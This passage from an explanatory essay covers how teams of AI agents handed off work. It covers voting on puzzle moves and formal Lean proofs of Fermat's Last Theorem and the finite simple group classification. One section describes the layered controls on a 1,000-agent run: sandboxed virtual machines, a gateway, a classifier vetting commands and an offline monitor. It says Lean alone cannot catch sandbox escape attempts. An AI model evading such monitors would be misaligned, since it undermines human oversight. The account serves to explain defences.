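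The formula assumes that errors in different answers are independent. To get closer to that, the program discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only around 90% of the time, and discarding the suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds. If a model is wrong more often than right about a step, and its wrong answers agree, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

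### Why the handoff had to lose almost nothing

If each handoff had a 0.001% chance of losing something essential, the chance of losing nothing essential over a million handoffs would be 0.99999^1,000,000, which is about e^−10, or 0.005%. For that chance to be 95%, the chance of loss per handoff would have to be about one in 20 million. The estimated loss rate in Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment was about 700,000 times higher.

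The puzzle allows such reliable handoffs because its complete state is tiny. Each of the 20 disks is on one of three pegs, and the rules fix the order of disks on each peg, so there are 3^20 possible positions, or about 3.5 billion. A 32-bit note is enough to identify any one position. By contrast, an executor that reads an airline's website can't list everything on it that might later matter.

Meyerson and colleagues also gave the agents a known strategy in every prompt, because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan rather than find one. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. Knowing the right answers let them measure the model's accuracy on 10,000 random moves beforehand and calculate how many votes they needed. Developers usually can't do this for open-ended work, where votes are also harder to count because correct answers in prose rarely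 match word for word.

The researchers call the result a multi-agent advantage, meaning a solution that a single agent couldn't reach. That is true of an agent working in one long conversation, but a single agent that cleared its context after every move, kept only the current position and voted on its own answers would be doing the same thing as the multi-agent system.

Giving each agent more moves would have made the voting much more expensive, because the copies would have to agree on a whole sequence of moves. By the paper's formula, with 99% accuracy per move, agents that made 100 moves each would cost about twice as much as agents that made one, and agents that made 1,000 each would cost more than 10,000 times as much. On the ledger, where every handoff had a cost and there was no vote, the best number according to the theory was four or five transactions per agent.

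### How agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable version, written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them what to prioritise. Like the agents in the puzzle, the Claude agents had a known route to follow, which Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, identifies as Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of the argument.

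The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on. As Martin describes, any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up in the graph which unproved parts were ready to work on. The graph therefore did much of a planner's job, and no agent had to keep the whole project in its context.

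Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record of the run, calls each entry in the graph a card. A card holds one statement, and also a proof once the platform has accepted one. The agents wrote statements, reviewed each other's and proved them. To use an earlier result, an agent needed only its statement, even if the proof ran to thousands of lines. Such a statement is a much better handoff than a researcher's summary of web pages, because Lean has already checked the omitted proof.

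#### Wrong estimates, false statements and copied work

The agents also passed on estimates of how hard each part would be, and some were badly wrong. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that the proof needed a theorem already estimated at months of work. A different step, estimated at weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because the agent had already written the hard part for another proof.

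False statements could waste more time, since an agent might work for hours on something it could never prove, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone began a proof. On the last morning, a reviewer approved a false lemma after reasoning through one case without calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone started the proof. The reviewers in this project looked for faults in others' work, unlike many members of the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested.

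Working on separate cards also led agents to repeat each other's work. In its own assessment, written about two weeks after the run, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Repetition doesn't stop a proof from passing Lean's checks, but it makes the proof hard to maintain. After an upgrade to Lean and its main library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a later project that Axiom organised as a single library for people and agents to reuse. The library has about 16 million lines and covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

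#### From "Proved" to a complete check

Late on the eleventh day, the platform marked the theorem "Proved". It had checked each card separately, assuming the cards below it were correct, so two statements could each rely on the other and both pass. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, checked them for circular dependencies, and the next day built everything as one project. Two outside checking tools then accepted the proof.

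Before these checks, someone on the team asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalised. An agent answered that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This answer kept the kind of qualification that was often lost in the summaries described in earlier sections.

### A thousand agents and their safety controls

In November, Martin and colleagues at Anthropic reported a second proof of the theorem, which 1,000 agents had written using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. This time a lead agent was the clear planner, with instructions to divide the work among 999 helpers. The agents had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing them. They claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database, and put their proofs in a shared repository, where a grader checked them.

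The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first project, or about two million per agent, and its proof was a seventh as long. But the comparison favours the larger team because it had a newer model and started with 60 exact statements to prove, the definitions they used and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Much of the hardest planning was therefore already done.

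In earlier trials with 100 agents sharing one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the 1,000-agent run, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine.

Each agent had no internet access and could reach only the model, the database and the repository, through a gateway that passed on its requests. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Anthropic combined these controls because it considers no single layer enough to contain a team of agents.

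The controls serve a different purpose from Lean, which can reject a bad proof but can't detect whether an agent tried to get out of its sandbox or damage another agent's files. Like the permission checks that Sun and colleagues tested, the controls don't depend on a handoff note.

### How Axiom checked the enormous theorem

In mathematics, a group describes symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

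People seem to have done more of the planning in this project than in Anthropic's. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues present the agents' starting blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The blueprint arranges statements from 139 papers and books under 108 milestones. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the project also divided the work into about 380 smaller tasks. The finished project lists 715 papers and books, which suggests that the blueprint left the agents a lot more to find.

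Many of the problems came from the published proof. Mathematicians also hand work to each other by citing theorems from earlier papers, and some of these theorems had lost a condition in the process. This is the same kind of loss as a refund rule that no longer mentions the date on the doctor's letter. Most of the errors were minor, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as significant.

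The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. A step in its 1986 proof was false, and 虎嗅网 gives the group PSL₂(49) as the counterexample. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. Axiom took a different route to it, which required a new result in group theory. People had relied on the faulty argument for decades, but it could not pass Lean's checks.

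### What a proof checker can and can't catch

Suppose agents prove each of 29,511 theorems correctly 99% of the time. If nobody checks the proofs, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 10^129. If a checker rejects every bad proof and the agents try again, they need an average of only 1.01 attempts per theorem. Agents that succeed only 10% of the time need an average of ten attempts, provided that the statements are true and each attempt has the same chance of success. Unlike voting, checking can work even when the right answer is not the most common one, because the right answer has to appear only once.

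A bad handoff therefore wastes time and tokens but doesn't make a false proof pass. If one agent notes that a lemma holds for all curves when it holds only for some, the next agent may plan a proof around it, but Lean will reject the step that uses the lemma without its condition. The airline example has no such check to prevent the planner from using a refund rule without its condition.

Mistakes in the intermediate statements also tend to get caught. An agent can't prove a false statement, and if a statement is too weak, the proof that depends on it will fail. No later proof depends on the final statement, so if that one is too weak, the mistake can go unnoticed. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only n = 3 would be true and far easier to prove, and Lean would accept it under the full theorem's name.

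For this reason, Anthropic used a tool that compared the final statement with a reference file written using only Lean's standard mathematical library. This was fairly easy because the theorem takes one line to state. The classification is harder to check this way because its statement depends on definitions of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. An error in one definition could change what the theorem means, so people who understand the subject still have to read the definitions.

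The names of intermediate results can also mislead readers. Anthropic's proof contains restricted versions of several well-known theorems, and its documentation warns against citing them as the general results. These versions are strong enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but weaker than their names suggest. Lean will reject a proof if an agent uses one of them as though it were the general theorem, but a person who reads only the list of theorems has no such check.

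Software tests offer some of the same protection, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include. In one example from *SWE-Residual*, a faulty repair passed the project's own tests. A Lean proof covers every case of the statement it proves, which is why Anthropic and Axiom could build on the work of agents that often made mistakes.
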